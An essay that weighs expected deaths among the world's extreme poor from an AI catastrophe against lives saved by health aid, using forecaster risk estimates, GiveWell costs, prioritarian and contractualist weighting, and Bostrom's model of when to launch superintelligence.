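An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 811 million people in extreme poverty, roughly a tenth of humanity. In surveys of experts and forecasters, the typical estimate of this risk ranges from 0.38% to 5%, though the higher figure also covers outcomes in which people survive. Those estimates imply between 3 million and 41 million expected deaths among the extremely poor. Meanwhile, nearly 5 million children die each year before they turn 5, mostly in poorer countries and mostly from preventable or treatable causes.

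### Counting the global poor

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if their household has less than $3.00 per person per day, after adjusting for local prices. It set this international poverty line at the median of the national poverty lines in low-income countries. A higher line of $8.30 is typical of upper-middle-income countries. The next table uses figures for 2026 from the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

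| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 100% |
| Below $8.30 a day | 3.7 billion | 45% |
| Below $3.00 a day | 811 million | 10% |

These counts change often. The UN's *No poverty* gives 826 million extremely poor people for the same year. When the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 in 2025, partly because of new price data, its count for 2022 rose by 125 million. A revision of that size matters little here, because estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more.

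Many of the extreme poor are children. According to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*, 46% of them were under 15 in 2023. The World Bank's *Child Poverty* reports that people under 18 make up more than half of the extreme poor but only 30% of the world's population. *Children in Monetary Poor Households* (Lara Ibarra, Salmeron Gomez and colleagues, 2025) notes that these figures are based on the assumption that households share their resources equally. They therefore miss any child who gets too little in a household just above the poverty line.

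### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger et al., 2025) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants were experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They argued with each other for months and then estimated the risks up to 2100. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

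| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together, and later events don't clearly favour either group. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035 and the experts in about 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of the long-term risk. But the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of that risk.

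The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues (2025). In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", whether or not the question limited the period to the next 100 years.

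Other respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome when it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the researchers' answers must depend partly on the wording. Many of them may have thought little about the subject. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and resources.

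Both sets of estimates also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. It seems best to treat them as a range of informed opinion and check whether a conclusion holds at both ends.

### Loss of control without extinction

The researchers' survey combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could involve far fewer deaths. If AI systems permanently took power from humans but left them alive, this would be a disaster on most views, but it might not kill any poor people. If half of the researchers' 5% is for disempowerment without mass death, the figure for extinction is 2.5%, and the expected number of deaths is also halved. The survey doesn't show how respondents divided their estimates, so 5% is an upper limit for the typical respondent's estimate of extinction.

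The tournament's figures are better here because they refer to deaths. The next table multiplies a range of probabilities by the number of people in each group. The arithmetic is illustrative and assumes the catastrophe happens soon.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths below $3.00 a day | Expected deaths below $8.30 a day | Expected deaths, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | 14 million | 31 million |
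| 1% | 8 million | 37 million | 82 million |
| 3% | 24 million | 111 million | 246 million |
| 5% | 41 million | 185 million | 410 million |
| 10% | 81 million | 370 million | 820 million |

If the probability of extinction is 5%, for example, there is a 95% chance that no poor person dies this way and a 5% chance that all 811 million do.

A catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of the people alive now, because many of them will already have died of other causes. Those it did kill would lose fewer years of life. The expected number of deaths among people now living in extreme poverty falls from 41 million to about 23 million under these illustrative assumptions: a 5% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, extremely poor people under 15 are 7 on average and the others 35, and all would otherwise live to 65. If the danger is concentrated in the next decade or two, the figure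 is closer to 41 million.

### How much would these deaths count?

Since aid mostly saves young children and extinction would kill poor people of all ages, prioritarians can't count 41 million expected deaths in a catastrophe the same as 41 million child deaths from malaria.

The World Bank's estimate that 46% of the extreme poor are under 15 allows a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that their ages are spread evenly between birth and 15, and those of the rest evenly between 15 and 65. It also assumes that everyone would otherwise live to 65 with the same well-being each year. Each person's lifetime well-being includes a fixed credit worth five years of a poor person's life, which keeps the weight on newborns finite. The table gives the average weight of a death among the extreme poor in an immediate extinction, relative to the death of a poor child at age 2.

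| γ | Average weight (death at 2 = 1) | 41 million expected deaths count as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 26 million deaths at 2 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 19 million deaths at 2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 13 million deaths at 2 |

So among the poor, giving more priority to the worse off makes saving small children more valuable relative to preventing extinction. But the table covers only the extreme poor. Nine out of ten people killed in an extinction would be above the $3.00 line, and their deaths count too.

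### Catastrophes short of extinction

If everyone dies, the poor and the rich die at the same rate, but in a smaller catastrophe the poor might die at a much higher rate. The tournament's participants thought such catastrophes more likely than extinction. Subtracting each group's median forecast for extinction from its median forecast for catastrophe suggests that the AI experts put the probability of a smaller catastrophe at about 9% and the superforecasters at 1.75%. These are rough estimates, because the difference between two medians may not equal the median difference.

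The next table applies these probabilities to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold. It shows expected deaths among the extreme poor if they die at the average rate and if they die at three times that rate. The calculations are illustrative.

| Whose estimates | Extinction | Smaller catastrophe, average death rate | Smaller catastrophe, triple death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
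| AI experts | 24 million | 7 million | 22 million |
| Superforecasters | 3.1 million | 1.4 million | 4.3 million |

If the poor are especially vulnerable, smaller catastrophes could account for about as many of their expected deaths as extinction does. No AI catastrophe has happened, so evidence about their vulnerability has to come from other disasters, such as pandemics and famines. These are only analogies, though one feared scenario is that people will use AI to create a new disease.

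The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 was far deadlier in poor places. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray et al., 2006) used death records to calculate that the pandemic killed about 0.2% of the population in Denmark and 4.4% in one part of India. Differences in income explained about half of the variation in death rates between places. The paper estimated that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in 2004, 96% of them in developing countries.

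COVID-19 was different because it mostly killed the old. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin et al., 2022) found that infected people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die as infected people of the same age in rich countries. Yet the overall death rate among the infected was similar, because populations in developing countries are younger. Being younger would not protect the poor from a disease that was equally dangerous at every age. Prioritarians would also note that the extra deaths at a given age fall on people whose lives have been worse up to then.

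Famine can kill the poor even when there is enough food. An estimated 2 to 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that there was more food in Bengal that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Prices rose much faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer afford to eat. A catastrophe that disrupted trade or employment could have the same effect.

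Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled famine after a nuclear war, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. If countries stopped trading food, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most of these people would live far from any explosion. But the cooling would be worst at middle and high latitudes, where many of the richest countries are, so the poor wouldn't necessarily die at a higher rate.

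The poor might even do better than the rich if electricity and industry failed. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that yields of the main crops would fall by 35% to 48% once stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide ran out. It mentions cyberattacks as a possible cause of such a failure, which makes this the closest analogy to some AI scenarios. Europe and the Americas would suffer some of the largest losses, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer machines and chemicals. According to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025), nearly three quarters of the extreme poor live in rural areas, and 71% live in Sub-Saharan Africa.

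This advantage would not help a family that buys most of its food or depends on imported medicine. More than half of the extreme poor live in countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, where governments can do little in an emergency. Rich countries in crisis would probably also stop sending aid. The poor seem likely to die at a higher rate than other people in a severe pandemic, but in a collapse of industry their death rate could be higher or lower.

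A smaller catastrophe would also push some survivors into poverty. The World Bank describes most of the 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day as one shock away from falling back. Some eventual victims of a long crisis would therefore be people who are not counted among the extreme poor today.

### How many deaths could aid prevent?

The UN's child mortality group estimates that 4.8 million children died before the age of 5 in 2023, 2.3 million of them in their first month. The global rate was 37 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with about 5 in high-income countries. As a rough illustration, if every country had matched the high-income rate, just over 4 million fewer children would have died that year.

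This is a generous estimate of what aid could achieve. Rich countries have hospitals, clean water and trained midwives almost everywhere, and no aid programme can provide these quickly. Some of the children were also above the extreme poverty line. But many children still don't get vaccines, bed nets, antibiotics or treatment for diarrhoea, all of which are cheap.

Known measures could prevent many other deaths. The figures below come from the World Health Organization and, for AIDS, from UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease.

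| Cause | Deaths | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.23 million | 2024 |
| AIDS-related illness | 630,000 | 2024 |
| Malaria | 610,000 | 2024 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 260,000 | 2023 |

Children under five account for about three quarters of the malaria deaths, so adding this table to the total for under-fives would count those deaths twice. Most of the other deaths are among adults.

A 5% risk of extinction means 41 million expected deaths among the extremely poor. That is about ten years of the child deaths that would be avoided if death rates everywhere matched those in rich countries. At a 0.38% risk, it is less than one year of them. The AI estimates are also for a single event at any time up to 2100 or beyond, and preventable child deaths will continue every year throughout that period, though probably at a falling rate if health programmes keep their funding.

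### The aid cuts of 2025

That funding is now much less secure. Grants for reducing poverty had already fallen by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to the UN. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled more than four fifths of its programmes. Britain, Germany and France also reduced their aid budgets.

In *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that had received different amounts of USAID money, and estimated that this aid had prevented 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. They projected that deep cuts to USAID lasting until 2030 would cause about 14 million additional deaths, with an uncertainty range of 8 million to nearly 20 million. Children under 5 would account for 4.5 million of the projected deaths.

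This method may credit USAID with some improvements that had other causes, and other donors or governments may replace part of the lost money. But a different method gives a result of similar size. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur (2025) of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, added up estimates for separate programmes such as HIV treatment and vaccination, and concluded that American aid had been saving roughly 3.3 million lives a year. The cuts have not ended all of those programmes.

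Early estimates suggest child deaths have already stopped falling. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers* report (2025) estimated that they would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Its 2024 figure is lower than the UN group's total for 2023 because the report uses a different model. War, debt and weak health systems also affect child mortality, so the cuts aren't the only cause of the increase.

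The projected 14 million deaths roughly equal the expected deaths among the extreme poor from a 1.7% risk of extinction (illustrative arithmetic). Unlike deaths in an AI catastrophe, these are the predicted result of decisions governments have already made, and restoring the money could still prevent some of the deaths.

### Lives at stake and lives saved

These totals don't show what an extra dollar would achieve. Suppose a grant to AI safety would reduce a 5% risk of extinction by one part in a million. This would avert about 41 deaths among the extreme poor in expectation. If the same grant would instead prevent 100 such deaths from a disease that kills only a few thousand people a year, fighting the disease would save more poor lives, even though it threatens far fewer.

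A large problem can be hard to reduce with more money because nobody knows what would work or because others have already paid for the best projects, while a small one can have a cheap remedy that still lacks a funder. The aid cuts increased the number of lives at stake. They may also have increased what a new donation can achieve, because some clinics and vaccination programmes that used to have secure funding now need money.

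## Which does more for the same money?

At about $5,000 per life, $1 billion of aid would save 200,000 people, most of them small children. In an illustrative calculation, $1 billion of AI safety work would do as much good if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points under the unweighted sum, 0.005 points at γ = 1 and 0.014 points at γ = 2. Published guesses of how much that money would reduce the risk range from well below these figures to well above them.

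### What $1 billion of aid buys

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the average cost of saving a life through four programmes, based on GiveWell's grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost of protecting one child | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 a year | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine in the high-risk months | $7 | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who get their babies vaccinated | $146 | $4,500 |
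| Bed nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Protecting a child from malaria costs very little, but nearly all the children who get the medicine would have lived anyway. The medicine saves about one life for every 570 children who get it.

A round figure of $5,000 is towards the upper end of this range and close to what GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* implies. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in its 2025 reporting year and expects this to save about 86,000 lives, which comes to just under $5,000 each. This overstates the cost per life, because the $427 million includes grants with other main aims, such as reducing anaemia, while the 86,000 lives come only from grants that mainly aim to prevent deaths.

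The next $1 billion will probably save fewer lives than the last, since funders try to pay for the best programmes first. GiveWell compares every grant with giving the same money as cash to people in poverty. It funds programmes that it thinks do at least six times as much good as cash, a minimum it has lowered from eight times since last year. It rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times, so a grant that only just qualifies does about a quarter as much good per dollar.

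Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, would give $1 billion that year instead of the $175 million it had planned. Coefficient Giving expects the growth in GiveWell's funding to help tens of thousands more children survive to age 5, well short of 200,000. Some of the money pays for other benefits, such as iron in flour. Over the previous decade, Coefficient Giving committed slightly more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believes that it saved over 100,000 lives, at an average cost of roughly $10,000 per life.

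Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that the new money will lower what each further dollar achieves, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good programmes than it can afford. Of the $3.5 billion, $2 billion is for fighting malaria.

Some aid may be much cheaper. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, raised about $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030. Its head has said that every $1.5 billion shortfall puts 1.1 million lives at risk, which implies a cost of about $1,400 per life. That claim was part of an appeal for money, so it deserves some scepticism.

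GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and warns people not to take them literally. Even good trials can mislead when conditions change. Trials of vitamin A found that it reduced young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell now assumes a reduction of 1% to 11% in the places it models. Still, researchers can count children, deaths and bed nets, and correct an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

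### Counting heads

The simplest comparison gives every death the same weight:

break-even cut in risk = lives saved by aid ÷ people who would die in an extinction

Suppose the aid would save 200,000 lives and 8.2 billion people are alive. A grant would then do as well as the aid if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0024 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9976%.

This is an absolute cut, so it is easier to achieve if the risk is large. It is about one part in 2,000 of a 5% risk, but about one part in 160 of the 0.38% risk that the typical superforecaster gave. People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should therefore expect less from work on AI safety, unless they also think the remaining risk is unusually easy to remove.

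If we count only the 811 million people in extreme poverty, the break-even rises tenfold, to 0.025 points. Applying the prioritarian weights for poor people of different ages raises it further, to about 0.05 at γ = 1 and 0.08 at γ = 2. Someone who cares only about the global poor could use these numbers, but prioritarians can't, because they also give some weight to the deaths of better-off people.

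### Adding the weights

Suppose aid saves a 2-year-old who has 4 units of well-being a year and would live to 65, and that the average victim of extinction is 30, has 7 units a year and would otherwise live to 75. We find the new break-even by multiplying the 0.0024 points by the value of averting the child's death and dividing by the value of averting the average victim's death.

The table uses illustrative numbers to separate the effect of the child's age from the effect of poverty. The age column compares a death at 2 with a death at 30 when both people have the average victim's 7 units a year and lifespan of 75. The poverty column compares the poor child's death with the death of a 2-year-old who has the average victim's prospects. Multiplying the two columns gives the weight of the poor child's death relative to the average victim's.

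| Rule | Age | Poverty | Combined weight | Break-even, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.0020 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.0039 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 3.8 | 0.0093 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 24 | 1.7 | 42 | 0.10 |

AI safety does slightly better under the unweighted sum than under the head count. The child loses more years than the average victim, but each year has less well-being, so the child loses 252 units of well-being and the average victim loses 315.

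Priority to the worse off then moves the comparison towards aid. At γ = 1, under the ex post rule, the break-even is 4.8 times as high as under the unweighted sum. The child's age accounts for a factor of 2.4 and poverty for a factor of about 2. Poverty halves the weight of the child's death under the unweighted sum but barely changes it under the ex post rule, where its entry in the table is close to 1.

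Age matters far more at γ = 2. The break-even is then 53 times as high as under the unweighted sum, with age contributing a factor of 15 and poverty only 3.5. Most of the apparent priority for the poor is therefore priority for people who have lived for only two years. If a charity could save 2-year-olds with average prospects at the same price, doing so would be worth more than half as much as saving poor 2-year-olds.

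Under the ex ante rule, the whole change at γ = 1 comes from poverty, because a 2-year-old who can expect to reach 65 isn't especially badly off compared with an adult who can expect to reach 75.

### Children among the victims

The break-even of 0.10 at γ = 2 is misleading because it treats all 8.2 billion victims as 30-year-olds. Many would be small children, and g is too sharply curved at that γ for one person of average age to represent everyone.

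Suppose instead that the victims' ages run evenly from birth to 60, so the average is still 30. About 680 million of them are under 5. At γ = 2, without the fixed credit that limits the weight of newborn deaths, any cut in extinction risk, however small, would count for more than saving 200,000 two-year-olds. The next table therefore includes a credit worth five years of a poor person's life. The arithmetic is illustrative.

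| Rule | Everyone aged 30, no credit | All ages, with the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 0.0093 | 0.0053 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

The second column is the better guide. At γ = 2, the advantage that strong priority gives to aid shrinks from a factor of 53 to about 7. Increasing the credit from one year to ten only lowers the break-even at γ = 2 from 0.021 to 0.011.

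The cost of aid matters about as much as the moral theory. The next table applies the same method to several costs per life, and its last two columns use the ex post rule.

| Cost per life saved by aid | Lives saved for $1 billion | Unweighted sum | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | 730,000 | 0.0072 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| $3,500 | 290,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | 0.020 |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0053 | 0.014 |
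| $10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.0071 |

A utilitarian who trusts Gavi's figure needs a larger cut in AI risk than a prioritarian with γ = 1 who thinks aid costs $5,000 per life.

These break-evens count only extinction. Work on AI safety might also prevent smaller catastrophes, which forecasters think are more likely. As an illustration, if it reduced both risks by the same proportion and a smaller catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the head-count break-even would fall by about a quarter using the AI experts' forecasts and by about a third using the superforecasters'.

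### What does money do to AI risk?

There are few published estimates, and the ones below all date from 2022 or earlier. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, once estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. This could mean one percentage point or one hundredth of the existing risk. The estimate of $375 per life discussed at the start used one hundredth of the existing risk. On its assumptions, $3 billion over 30 years buys a cut of 0.1 percentage points, so $1 billion buys about 0.033. If 80,000 Hours meant one percentage point, $1 billion would buy ten times as much.

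Another figure comes from a proposal for a ".01% Fund", which would look for projects that cut the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by 0.01 percentage points for between $100 million and $1 billion. This was a target for choosing projects, and nobody had shown that enough such projects existed. Part of the reasoning behind it concerned refuges where a small group could survive. A refuge might prevent extinction even if almost everyone died, including nearly all the poor, so it would do very little for the people this comparison counts.

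An estimate for pandemic prevention is much lower. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by one hundredth of its level. If that risk is 3% this century, $1 billion buys a cut of 0.00012 percentage points. They called the estimate conservative, and AI research is very different work.

The table uses these figures to calculate an illustrative effect of $1 billion. The second and third rows allow for the diminishing returns the commenter guessed at.

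| Estimate | Cut in risk, percentage points | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, AI | 0.033 | $375 |
| The same, with returns 10 times lower | 0.0033 | $3,750 |
| The same, with returns 100 times lower | 0.00033 | $37,500 |
| Target of the .01% Fund | 0.01 to 0.1 | $125 to $1,250 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pandemics | 0.00012 | $104,000 |

If the first row is right, AI safety beats aid that saves a life for $5,000 under all four rules. If returns are 10 times lower, it still beats aid under the unweighted sum but loses under every prioritarian rule in the table. If they are 100 times lower, it loses under all four. The bottom of the .01% Fund's range would be enough for AI safety to beat aid at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2.

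Giving priority to the worse off can change the answer, but only when the real effect of the money lies within a fairly narrow range. Moving from the unweighted sum to γ = 2 raises the break-even point sevenfold, while the three AI rows differ by a factor of 100. For most people unsure about this choice, better evidence about AI safety would help more than a better value of γ.

That evidence will be hard to get. Nobody can run a controlled trial of how AI safety research affects the probability of extinction, because there is only one world to study. Researchers can test whether a technique makes today's AI systems behave better, but estimating how much that changes the probability of extinction requires guessing what future systems will be like and whether their developers will use the technique. People who work on AI safety also tend to give higher estimates of what it achieves, perhaps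 because they know more, or because people who think the work is useless choose other jobs.

Some AI safety work may increase the risk of a catastrophe. Some people who support spending on AI safety doubt whether past efforts, apart from bringing new researchers into the field, have done more good than harm. None of the estimates in the table includes this possibility.

### Average guesses and middle guesses

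Under the ex post rule, a grant's value is proportional to how much it cuts the probability of catastrophe. A prioritarian who is unsure which estimate of that cut is right should therefore use the average of the estimates, weighted by their likelihood. This means a grant with a small chance of a large effect can be very valuable.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the first three rows of the table are equally likely. The middle figure is 0.0033 points, which is too low for the grant to do more than aid under any prioritarian rule. But the average is 0.012 points, which is enough at γ = 1 and nearly enough at γ = 2. Almost all of that average comes from the most optimistic row. If a fourth, equally likely possibility is that the grant raises the risk by 0.033 points, the average falls to about 0.0009 and aid does more under every rule.

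This makes the case for AI safety more fragile than the case for malaria prevention. A donor who gives $1 billion to bed nets may save half or twice as many children as expected, but is very unlikely to save none. Prioritarianism doesn't count this reliability as a reason in itself to choose aid, though some people do, because it gives no extra weight to a benefit for being certain. It does require an honest estimate of the average benefit, and a donor who can't say why an AI safety grant would reduce the risk at all has little basis for assuming a large reduction.

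Because of diminishing returns, the comparison depends on how much others have already spent. One group of analyses assumed that each doubling of spending on AI safety cuts risk by the same amount, so going from $10 billion to $20 billion achieves only as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. They found that AI safety spending costs less per present life saved than GiveWell's charities for about the first $3 billion.

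Coefficient Giving thinks that GiveWell's programmes lose effectiveness more slowly than Coefficient's other global health work as budgets grow, because distributing nets and medicines is easier to expand than research. If AI safety research also loses effectiveness faster than GiveWell's programmes, an early $1 billion could do more good in AI safety, while a later $1 billion could do more good in aid.

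### If the child dies in the catastrophe

A child saved from malaria may later die in an AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction ten years from now. A child saved at age 2 would normally gain 63 years of life. If the catastrophe happens, the child will die at 12 and lose the last 53 of those years. The risk therefore reduces the expected gain by 5.3 years, or about 8%.

Prioritarian weights make this loss smaller. In an illustrative calculation using the ex post rule and the same credit as before, it is about 6% at γ = 1 and 3.5% at γ = 2. Even if the catastrophe happens, the child lives ten years longer than if they had died of malaria, and those early years carry the most weight. The risk must be both very high and very near to remove most of the value of aid. A 50% risk ten years from now would remove 42% of the years gained.

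The delay also affects how much AI safety work achieves. Someone who is 30 today will be 40 when the catastrophe comes and will lose 35 years instead of 45. If we count only people alive now, this matters more than the loss on the aid side, so the unweighted break-even rises from 0.0020 to 0.0023 points. If we also count children who will be born in the next ten years whatever anyone does, the victims will be roughly as young and as numerous as they are today, and the break-even falls slightly, to 0.0018 points.

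Aid and AI safety also make each other slightly more valuable, since cutting the risk of extinction protects the children whom aid has saved. But a cut of 0.005 percentage points prevents only about 10 expected deaths among 200,000 children, which is far too few to justify treating the two kinds of spending as a package.

The risk has a larger effect on when to give. A donor who waits ten years to start giving aid faces a 10% chance that nobody will be left to help, which is a reason to give sooner. Coefficient Giving also concludes that a fixed budget for global health does more good if spent sooner, because advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later.

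### The contractualist case for malaria aid

Contractualists compare claims person by person, so they would reject all these comparisons, which add up very small benefits to billions of people. Rethink Priorities explains the argument with an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks in the room that transmits the World Cup final, and rescuing him means cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

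Rethink Priorities extends this to risks by using a version of contractualism in which the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act improves that person's own prospects. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably wins, even though helping her would prevent half a death in expectation and helping the others would prevent two.

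Numbers can still count. If 1,000 people each had a 49% risk of dying, a contractualist could help them instead of one person with a 50% risk, because each of their claims is nearly as strong as that person's. A 1% risk is too far below 50% for numbers to count in this way.

Malaria medicine costs $7 per child and saves one life per $4,000 spent, so it cuts each child's risk of death by roughly 1 in 570. An AI safety grant that only just broke even at γ = 1 would cut everyone's risk by about 1 in 20,000. By this illustrative arithmetic, the child's claim is about 35 times as strong as anyone's claim to the AI grant, which is similar to the 50-fold gap between Amy's claim and each of her rivals'.

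Rethink Priorities accepts that contractualism, too, would favor AI safety if the danger from AI were high enough and near enough, and if money could reduce it enough. At the top of the .01% Fund's range, $1 billion would cut everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000. The child's claim would then be less than twice as strong as anyone else's, and the much larger number of people with a claim to AI safety could tip the choice toward it. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people should be so optimistic.

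### A prioritarian reply

A prioritarian can agree about Jones but disagree about Amy. Each football viewer loses only ten minutes of a match, however things turn out. But if we help Amy, two of the 200 people will die in expectation, and each of those two has as much at stake as she does. We don't know who they are, but Parfit's reply about Tom and Ted applies here too, because not knowing who will lose doesn't make the loss smaller.

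Both prioritarian rules favour helping the 200 over helping Amy. If, for illustration, everyone is 30 and would otherwise live to 75, helping the 200 is worth four times as much as helping Amy under the ex post rule, whatever the value of γ. Under the ex ante rule with γ = 1, it is worth 3.4 times as much, because Amy's poor prospects give her some extra weight.

The verdict also looks doubtful if the choice comes up 201 times and each person takes Amy's place once. If we always help the person in the greatest danger, each person faces 200 separate 1% risks and has about a 13% chance of surviving them all. If we always help the others, each person faces a single 50% risk. Everyone would prefer the second policy for their own sake.

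The contractualist answer also depends on the size of the budget. A donor with $1 million can cut each person's risk from AI by perhaps 1 in 20 million, so contractualism clearly favors malaria aid. A group of donors with $100 billion could cut it by 1 in 200 if returns stayed constant, which would give everyone a stronger claim than a child has to malaria medicine. A larger aid budget doesn't strengthen each child's claim like this, since it mostly reaches more children. The same donors could therefore have reason to fund aid when acting separately but AI safety when acting together, even though each dollar achieves the same either way.

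Contractualists have a good answer to the argument about taking turns, which is that people don't actually take turns. Children in the poorest countries are in Amy's position year after year, and people in rich countries almost never are. A policy that is better for everyone if people take turns may be much worse for those who are always in the most danger. Prioritarians can partly recognise this complaint, since they count the death of a poor 2-year-old about twice as much as the average victim's at γ = 1 and nearly six times as much at γ = 2, when victims of all ages are included and the credit is applied. But they can't treat the complaint as decisive regardless of cost.

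## Could priority for the poor be a reason to accept more AI risk?

Priority for the poor could be a reason to accept more AI risk if advanced AI would give poor people much longer and better lives. A poor person has less to lose in a catastrophe than a rich person and more to gain if all goes well, so the poor person can reasonably accept a higher risk. But ex post prioritarianism makes both people more cautious than the unweighted sum of wellbeing does. The argument is also much weaker if few of the benefits would reach the poor.

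### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Comparisons between aid and AI safety usually assume that less AI risk is better. Bostrom challenged this assumption in early 2026 in his working paper on the timing of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and thinks the more common comparison to Russian roulette is misleading.

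The paper takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In its simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived, which gives them about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

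(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk is 33%. Better lives after a launch raise these limits. If success added 20 years and also made every remaining year twice as good, the limit would be 67% (illustrative arithmetic).

In the next model, people can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best delay, in years, is

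(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a twentieth of its level each year. The formula then gives a delay of just under nine years, and the launch would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone (illustrative arithmetic).

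Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little. When the risk is extremely high and isn't falling, it is best never to launch.

Bostrom then considers giving less weight to years in the distant future, which favours a later launch unless life afterwards would be so much better that people are impatient for it to start. Safety research may also go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of the cases he models, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

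### The prioritarian argument for speed

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for an early launch, because they "have less to lose and more to gain from rolling these dice". The old and the sick also can't wait long for better odds.

Bostrom argues that the poor cannot wait long either, because they have fewer years left than the rich despite being younger on average. In the example with a 50% risk, the best delay before launch is about nine years for a group with 40 years left, but about five for a group with 30 (illustrative arithmetic). Bostrom also considers whether a short life itself makes someone worse off, and rejects the two ways of counting years that would favour a longer delay.

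Bostrom argues for the prioritarian conclusion but does not model it, since none of the paper's appendices gives extra weight to the worse off.

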